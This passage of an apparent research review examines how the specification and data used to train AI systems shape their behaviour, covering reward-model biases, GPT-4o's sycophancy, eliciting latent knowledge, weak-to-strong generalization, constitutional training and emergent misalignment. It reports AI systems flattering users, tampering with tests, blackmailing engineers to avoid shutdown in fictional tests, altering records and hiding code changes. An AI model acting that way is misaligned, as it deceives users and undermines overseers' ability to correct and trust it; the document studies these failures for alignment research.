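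To correct this, the team created those examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had a language model add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models on these pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs were enough for each feature. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the reward models disagreed with people.

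| Feature | Change in disagreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The reward models had not favoured lists or agreement more than people did, so training against those features probably overcorrected. The answer with the added feature loses in every new pair, so these pairs cannot teach a reward model when a list is useful. Someone also has to know which features raters overvalue, and by how much, before generating the data.

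### More labels or better ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared the effects of data quantity and quality on a much larger scale. They gathered tens of millions of comparisons from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen set. When people and language models guided by human labels checked the comparisons first, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

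The team took some of the comparisons it had discarded because their labels failed the checks, swapped the winner and loser in each, and added them to the training data. This raised the final model's average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6, so the discarded labels must have been wrong more often than right.

The way people labelled the data also made a large difference. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, the team tried three procedures on similar sets of comparisons:

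| What the annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and other tools, under a strict protocol | 74.2 |

An annotator who looks up a fact no longer has to rely on how confident the answer sounds.

The best evidence that more data helps comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. As the data grew, the models got better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic, and their loss on these tests fell as a power law. They also became more neutral about style. Wang and colleagues suggest that some known weaknesses of reward models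 may come from too little data.

They are probably right about those weaknesses, but the source of the data also mattered. Of three models each trained on 800,000 pairs from a different forum, the StackExchange model scored 84.4% on a standard test, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. Votes on a technical answer depend partly on whether it works, so they may contain less of the bias the tests were designed to detect. Extra data did not consistently improve results on tests of subjective preference. The team thinks this is because some of those tests reward longer or richer answers, so a model that becomes neutral about style loses points.

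### Ratings from users

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses it assuming unlimited comparison data, which removes estimation error. When a user's question states a false belief, a small amount of optimisation makes the assistant agree more often if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones, and less often if correcting answers score higher. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model, and amplification is small if the assistant already corrects the user almost every time.

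The team added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions and generated 128 answers to each, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made the assistant more sycophantic on those questions but more truthful on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as chatbot users do, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested this conjecture.

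In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

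A shortage of ratings probably did not cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. More thumbs-up data would have measured the same preference more precisely. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using such data at all was risky, but OpenAI found the signal useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

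The tests before release partly shared the weakness of the training signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and got favourable results from their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Its other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. It later decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

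A company can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making an assistant more sycophantic. Applying this penalty requires a detector that recognises when an answer agrees with a false belief, even if only by omission. The detector will make mistakes, and an assistant trained against it may learn to exploit them.

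## Can a capable model work out what was meant?

A company that penalises sycophancy needs to detect answers that agree with a false belief. It could use a large language model, which has probably been trained on enough text to recognise that the belief is false. If such a model can make judgements like this in general, the company doesn't have to specify everything it wants. The specification only has to identify something the model has already learned from text by millions of people, and flawed ratings might be good enough for that.

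This is the best case for thinking that a large volume of data can make up for a poor specification. It rests on four claims:

- Predicting human writing well requires a good model of what people want.
- Designers can get at that knowledge, by asking questions or by further training.
- The knowledge is accurate enough to serve as an objective.
- Training can make a system pursue that objective, and not something else that fits the same data.

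### Asking a model what is good

Matthew Barnett defended the first three claims in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post is about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The broom's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about, and Soares called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI.

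Barnett distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, giving people a function that rates any outcome they ask about, and caring about the outcomes that function rates highly. Understanding alone doesn't provide the function, because the AI could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and it generally did what users meant. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function", with judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. MIRI had expected this to be hard, so Barnett thinks its researchers should now see alignment as somewhat easier. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

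A year later, Barnett restated the point more simply. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected a general system to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but language models usually do what the user intended. That describes chatbots well, but it is less true of models trained heavily against automatic checkers, which sometimes tamper with a test instead of solving the problem.

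Barnett thinks the specification can be a very short instruction to ask the model what is good. A commenter on the post replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves much. Another commenter answered that a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks context and is less capable than the system asking for advice, while a language model could be part of that system and share its knowledge.

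That is an advantage in speed and context, but it doesn't make the model's judgements more accurate. If a company optimises a system against those judgements, the model becomes a reward model. The system will then find outcomes that the model wrongly rates highly, as the language model in Gao and colleagues' experiments did. Good answers to ordinary moral questions are weak evidence that the model would judge such outcomes correctly.

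### Values as a simple concept

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asks whether training might connect a system to human values without anyone designing the connection. He starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so it contains their values in some sense, but nobody could easily point to the part that represents those values. Similarly, nobody could easily point to the part of a molecular simulation of a forest that represents the concept of a tree.

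Some neural networks have a simple representation of trees, such as a single unit that becomes active when a tree is present. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a tree that matters to things far away from it. The summary leaves out details such as the position of each molecule. Systems that can't track every molecule need such summaries to make predictions. Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. Wentworth has since expressed more confidence in the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions than in the claim that values themselves are.

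The next step is to train the system on data about what people want. That data is always a proxy, but Wentworth points out that noisy data may fit people's real values as well as it fits the proxy. A system that already has a simple representation of those values could score well by using it, and might never learn to model the raters instead, even though doing so would score higher. For this to work, the data has to be good enough to identify human values but too poor to reveal how the proxy differs from them. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meets both conditions, and that most objectives people use differ so much from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference.

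Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance if the simple representation exists, and the whole path about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was a system optimised to look as if it is working. Developers who try many objectives and keep whatever seems to work are also selecting on a proxy.

If Wentworth is right, more ratings from the same biased raters can do harm. A hundred comparisons are too few to reveal the WebGPT raters' slight preference for longer answers, so training on them would do little to change a reward model that started out scoring usefulness. The full dataset reveals the preference clearly, so training on it would tend to make the model score length as well.

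### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that it had never seemed hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the hard part is getting something into a system's preferences rather than its predictions, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because the preferences have to capture all of it. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't address the main obstacle. He accepts that models learn what people want, but denies that this makes it much easier to build a system that pursues it.

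MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued that the difference arises because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes in other subjects too, so training on almost any task helps to correct it. But a system can predict the economy perfectly whether or not it values human welfare. More general data therefore improves its knowledge without improving its goals.

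A commenter called 1a3orn objected that a loss function penalises whatever its designers choose. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, the loss function penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Feedback also becomes more detailed as the system learns. For example, once the system has learned not to lie, training can teach it the exceptions.

Bensinger replied with the example of designers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose that the AI wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that producing diamonds is the best way to do this because its programmers want diamonds. It then behaves just like an AI that wants diamonds and gets the same reward, because training rewards outputs with good labels, whatever goal produced them.

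This is underspecification again, but it is harder to detect than in CoinRun, where moving the coin was enough to separate the two goals. An AI that produces diamonds because its programmers want them would do so in any test it recognised as theirs, so more such tests would not help. The example shows that a reward can fail to distinguish between goals, but not that training is likely to produce the wrong one. 1a3orn thought that training instils only the behaviour it reinforces, and that designers can make that behaviour as sensitive to human morality as they like.

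Soares questioned whether the model's judgement is good enough, arguing that answering moral dilemmas as well as an ordinary person is not the same as "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". Barnett replied that GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as ordinary people can, and asked for a task that people could do but models still couldn't by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't do it directly either, though careful people could do it indirectly, for instance by designing a system to work out what humanity would want after reflection. Soares predicted that upcoming models trained only on text from before 1990 would not invent such indirect proposals, but added that this was only a loose test of the ability.

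Barnett considers it unreasonable, and inconsistent with MIRI's own examples, to demand better-than-human moral judgement. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be further from a burning building, and the device could grant the wish in a way that kills her. Any bystander could supply the judgement missing from that wish, and so could GPT-4. Barnett is right about examples like this, but a judge that only has to rule out obvious disasters doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as one whose scores a powerful system will maximise.

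They also disagree about what MIRI used to think. Bensinger doesn't think MIRI ever saw getting a function that people can query as an important part of the problem. Barnett cites a MIRI-associated page that says we would probably solve the whole problem if we had a function that took a physical description of the universe and returned our true notion of value. That function would have to be much better than GPT-4, so the passage doesn't settle whether MIRI expected ordinary human judgements to be hard to obtain.

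### A reporter that predicts the labeller

Designers may also find it hard to find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might look good only because they tamper with the cameras.

The main example is a vault containing a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The prediction model may represent the theft internally, but the footage it predicts looks fine. The owners therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People who study the footage supply the correct answers for training.

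Training could produce a reporter that honestly translates the information in the prediction model into an answer. It could also produce a simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the labeller is right. When the footage fools the labeller, only the simulator's answer matches the label, so more labels of the same kind favour the simulator.

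How quickly this happens depends on the inductive bias. Suppose training chooses the rule with the lowest total cost in bits, counting the length of the rule and the information needed to record the labels it fails to predict. Suppose also that the simulator is 10,000 bits longer, because it needs a model of what fools people, and that it predicts every label. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the honest reporter wastes on average

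$$H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits per label. The simulator becomes the cheaper rule after $10{,}000/H(\epsilon)$ labels:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels before the simulator wins |
|---|---|
| 1% | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 877,000 |
| 0.01% | 6.8 million |

Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows how Wentworth's window could close. With fewer labels, the honest reporter wins despite the labeling mistakes. Better labels keep the window open longer. If the mistakes were random, the simulator couldn't predict them and would never catch up. It would win from the start if it were simpler than the honest reporter.

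The owners could throw out every case where the footage might be misleading. The remaining labels would then fit both reporters, and which one training produced would depend on the inductive bias. The owners could also collect a different kind of label by opening the vault and checking. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they gave annotators search engines and other tools, which improved their reward model. This approach helps only in cases people can check.

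Others have tried to change the training method to penalise the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters if their answers are hard to predict, or if their answers change readily with the prediction model's internal state. A simulator might ignore most of that state, because the person it simulates sees only the footage. But a dishonest reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers, pick a situation that fits the footage, and answer as if it were real. Its answers would vary as the method requires without revealing anything about the diamond. When simulating a person is much simpler than translating the model's knowledge, this trick is also simpler than translating.

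Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. Such a counterexample doesn't show what training usually does. A commenter on a review of *Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects to the assumption that a policy will exploit every mistake in its reward. Rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, and a reward that is sometimes wrong about honesty might still mostly strengthen honest computations.

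### Strong students of weak teachers

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model copies its supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they used small models in place of fallible people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

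$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 72% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied everything from its supervisor, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

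The results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Often more than half for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% with some stronger ones |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% |

The language results are good evidence that a model need not learn its labels' mistakes. The students' earlier training on text gave them a better idea of the task than their labels did. Burns and colleagues also made students less likely to copy mistakes by adding a loss term that rewards a student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

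The last row is the most relevant to specification, because reward models are trained to predict which answers people prefer. It is also the least encouraging, because although a weakly supervised student improved on its supervisor there too, it got less than half the benefit of correct labels.

The advantage also tends to shrink as the supervisor falls further behind the student. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) examined this in image classification, with the older network AlexNet, taken at different stages of its training, as the supervisor. The student's ceiling was 74% accuracy. The student recovered much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that ceiling when the gap was small, and steadily less as the supervisor got worse. This is a problem for the use Burns and colleagues had in mind, in which people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

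Theoretical work helps to explain when a student can beat its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The simplest version uses squared error. Suppose the student can represent the truth $t$, and any average of two functions it can represent is another one it can represent. Training finds the function $s$ closest to the teacher's labels $w$. By the geometry of such closest points,

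$$\lVert s-t\rVert^2 \le \lVert w-t\rVert^2 - \lVert s-w\rVert^2$$

If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.10 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves because it can't represent some of the teacher's mistakes. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label doesn't disagree with its teacher, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The simulator in the vault is this flexible, since it can represent the labellers' mistakes perfectly.

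The same paper finds that the student's performance is limited by the teacher's accuracy and by how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy. It also reports that students trained for too long begin to overfit the weak labels. So extra training can undo the benefit, even if the labels stay the same.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) avoids some of the weak labels. It trains a classifier to identify questions that the strong model can already answer, and uses the strong model's own answers as labels for those. The weak supervisor then matters mainly on questions where the strong model is unsure.

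All these experiments are easier in one respect than the problem they stand in for. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to predict, but language models are trained on an enormous amount of text containing human mistakes. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's student models imitate a small model's errors.

### Finding knowledge without labels

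If labels teach a model to predict the labeller, designers might do better without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model yes-or-no questions, each once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a small probe to turn that activity into a probability that each answer was true, without using any correct answers. The probe only had to be confident and to give the two versions probabilities that added up to 1, as they should if exactly one is true.

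Truth satisfies that requirement, but so do other things, such as a labeller's opinion. A labeller who would accept "The diamond is there" would reject "The diamond is not there", so a probe that tracks the labeller's opinion is as consistent as one that tracks the truth. Which probe training finds depends on how prominently the model represents the truth and the labeller's opinion. Training without labels removes the pressure to copy human mistakes but doesn't add any pressure towards the truth.

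In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a related method. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that avoids logical contradictions and in which the model can predict each label well from the others. They then trained the model on those labels. This worked as well as training on correct labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and answers to questions about common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless. For tasks like these, the model had already learned what the designers wanted better than ordinary human labels could teach it.

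The method failed when the intended objective was not already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tried it with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. The model could not have learned from any amount of text that they had this preference in mind. A company that wants something unusual, such as shorter answers than most people like, still has to specify it.

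These methods are also hard to test on questions that people would answer incorrectly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argued that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, sometimes with help from another model when the records were long. Most experiments likewise use questions whose answers researchers know, so a model that reports the truth gets the same score as one that predicts what a well-informed researcher would say.

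## Can a clear statement or a few good examples replace many examples?

A company that wants shorter answers than most people like could write a hundred good short answers or state the preference in a sentence. Either would cost far less than collecting another million ratings, and could also correct the raters' bias towards length, which more ratings from the same people would not. But a mistake in the examples or the sentence would matter more, because so much depends on so little text.

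### A thousand good examples

In 2023, developers often used tens of thousands or even millions of examples to turn a language model into an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 in *LIMA*. They took 750 questions and answers from forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They looked for varied questions and a consistent style of answer. They then trained a 65-billion-parameter model on this set, without ratings or reinforcement learning.

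People compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They tended to prefer its answers to those of a same-sized model that the team had tuned on the 52,000 machine-written examples behind Alpaca, an earlier assistant. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, so GPT-4 was still clearly ahead. Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from its first training on raw text and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

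A smaller model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality scored half a point higher on average than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples, with ChatGPT grading on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without making the questions more varied brought sharply diminishing returns. But adding 30 hand-written dialogues to the original 1,000 examples greatly improved the large model's ability to hold a conversation.

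Someone still has to choose the right examples. The filter for LIMA's training data discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so the remaining answers would have trained a model to write at length, even if a company wanted brevity and however many it collected. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

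A small general set also teaches particular skills less well than a specialised set of the same size. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 general examples with 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. Models trained on the specialised examples did far better on those tasks. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that reasoning is less a matter of style than earlier work had implied. A thousand general examples seem to be enough to get a model to use a style of answering it already has, which is what a company that wants short answers needs.

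### Turning a text into training data

A written statement gives the rule directly, whereas a model has to infer the rule from examples. But training works on examples and rewards, so developers first have to convert the statement into one or the other.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced an influential way to do this, starting from a short list of principles. It works as follows:

1. A model that already tries to be helpful answers requests for something harmful.
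2. The designers show the model one of the principles. It criticises its answer in light of that principle and rewrites it.
3. The designers train a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. The designers fit a reward model to these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

People still rated answers for helpfulness, but nobody had to label them as harmful or harmless. If the designers changed their minds about what counts as harm, they could edit the list and run the process again instead of collecting new labels.

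*Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, also teaches the model the text itself. A reasoning model receives a request with the relevant part of a written policy, and writes out its thinking about the policy before it answers. A second model scores the results against the policy, and the designers keep the high-scoring ones. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt, so it has to learn what the policy says and when it applies. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy supplies the reward.

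*SpecAlign* (2026) argues that deliberative alignment still lacks a scalable way to produce data from a long document, and proposes a method that generates examples directly from the document. A developer could then produce a new dataset whenever the document changes.

### Adding the reasons

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) describes in detail the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic learned to train on it. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

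The team generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, then deleted the instruction before training on the answers. The assistant made the same choices as before but more often explained the ethical reasons for them. Misconduct fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the team repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The instruction may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

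The best dataset contained no scenarios like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | None | 22% |
| Assistant declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

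Nearly tripling the data helped, but the advice achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth as much data. To write the advice, Claude drafted a dilemma based on one section of the constitution, revised it and answered it. Claude then rewrote the answer while referring to that section. When the team skipped the rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra data.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

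They warn against training only on cases that resemble a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Better data has not removed every problem. After Anthropic reported its progress on blackmail, its researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

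Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar project with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations showing the desired traits improved results on all the safety tests, each of which differed from the training data in at least one important way. Training on documents that described Gemini as having those traits helped on most of the tests, but the documents were harder to get right, and early versions often severely damaged the model's other abilities. Models also learned to list the traits before they reliably acted on them, so a developer can't check whether this training worked by asking a model what it values.

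### When documents make little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had less success with documents. It tested midtraining, an extra stage between the first training on raw text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The paper compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose to behave well, another trained on as many documents in which they choose to behave badly, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

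On multiple-choice questions close to the content of the documents, the version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst, as expected. On chat tests, both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the version without, and on most tests they did about equally well. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks such as writing code, the averages did not differ significantly. Outside the multiple-choice questions, further reinforcement learning changed the results more than either set of documents did.

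Stories about badly behaved AI systems made a model behave better, which would be unexpected if it was imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that any document on the subject made the issue more prominent, which might have helped the model learn good behaviour later. It calls the results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

A shortage of documents probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got clear improvements from 14 million tokens of stories. A lack of reasons doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI's documents also gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. But Anthropic's documents described one particular assistant's character in detail, and Anthropic's later training included examples of good conduct, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The companies also used different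 models and tests, so these two studies can't show which difference mattered.

### Faults in the statement

A written specification can contradict itself or leave some cases undecided. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The team gave the requests to 12 models from four companies. The answers diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

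Different companies want different things, so it is more informative to compare five OpenAI models that are all supposed to follow the same published document, OpenAI's Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three other language models judge whether each answer complied, and took the majority vote. All five models failed to comply on 0.7% of requests where their answers were similar, and on 9.7% where their answers differed most. In examples of these failures, the team found principles that conflict with each other. In other cases, very different answers all complied, so the document gave no guidance on which was best.

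Any two judges agreed about what the document required only about 70% of the time. If a company used one of these judges to label training data, another would dispute about 30% of the labels on requests like these. More labels from the same judge would not settle which reading the company meant. The team designed these requests to be hard, so ordinary ones probably cause fewer disputes. Some of the shared failures may come from poor training rather than from the document.

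A model can learn the wrong rule from examples of a sensible one. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, so its researchers generated examples of unclear requests followed by suitable questions. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the user asked "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the set didn't include enough clear requests to show when the rule doesn't apply. As with CoinRun's fixed coin, a simpler rule, in this case always asking, fitted the data just as well as the intended one.

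The team addressed this by mixing in ordinary conversations and having a language model search each dataset for patterns that appeared too often. One such pattern was opening an answer with emotional reassurance. After the team removed examples with this pattern, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. Its score on a test of whether it encourages users' delusions hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have missed the habit.

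Writing the specification as a formula avoids ambiguous wording, but experts still make mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) observed experienced practitioners designing reward functions for a simple simulated task. The practitioners typically judged how good each action was on its own, whereas the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each step it spends next to a door and 10 points for going through it, which ends the task. Both numbers look sensible, but a robot with 100 steps can earn 100 points by waiting at the door.

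### A few thousand bad examples

If a small set of good examples can change a model's behavior in situations unlike any of them, a small set of bad ones might do the same. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, for instance, and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

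In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also got it with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. Because a score carries so little information, they suggest that general misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

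They looked for that representation by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. Several patterns had become more active, including one they call a "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of character from its first training on text. Making a malicious character more prominent is one way to make bad code more likely, but that character also behaves badly in other situations.

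The form of the examples also seems to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on requests and responses made from the same material did. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples do much more damage than others, and that the most damaging ones vary by model. The number of bad examples in a dataset is therefore only a rough guide to the risk.

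People disagree about how far the effect reaches. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that small open models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the best earlier open model, trained on insecure code. A commenter argued that this shows how poorly misconduct spreads from code to conversation, since the strong results came from training on one kind of bad advice and testing on another. The commenter added that Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected group of questions but only 5.7% of those fixed in advance. One of the researchers replied that it is a considerable step from recommending the wrong vitamin to advising a user to murder her husband.

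### Diluting the bad examples

Wang and colleagues tested whether correct examples would cancel out incorrect ones. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was incorrect. The table shows how often the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Share of incorrect examples | Code | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 18.2% |
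| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

By this measure, dilution works well, especially for code. But Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their test. A similar experiment by Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, is hard to use because they describe the damage to performance from 10–25% incorrect data as dramatic in the abstract but insignificant in the results section.

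The damage also seemed easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the model that gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the rate to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to about 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

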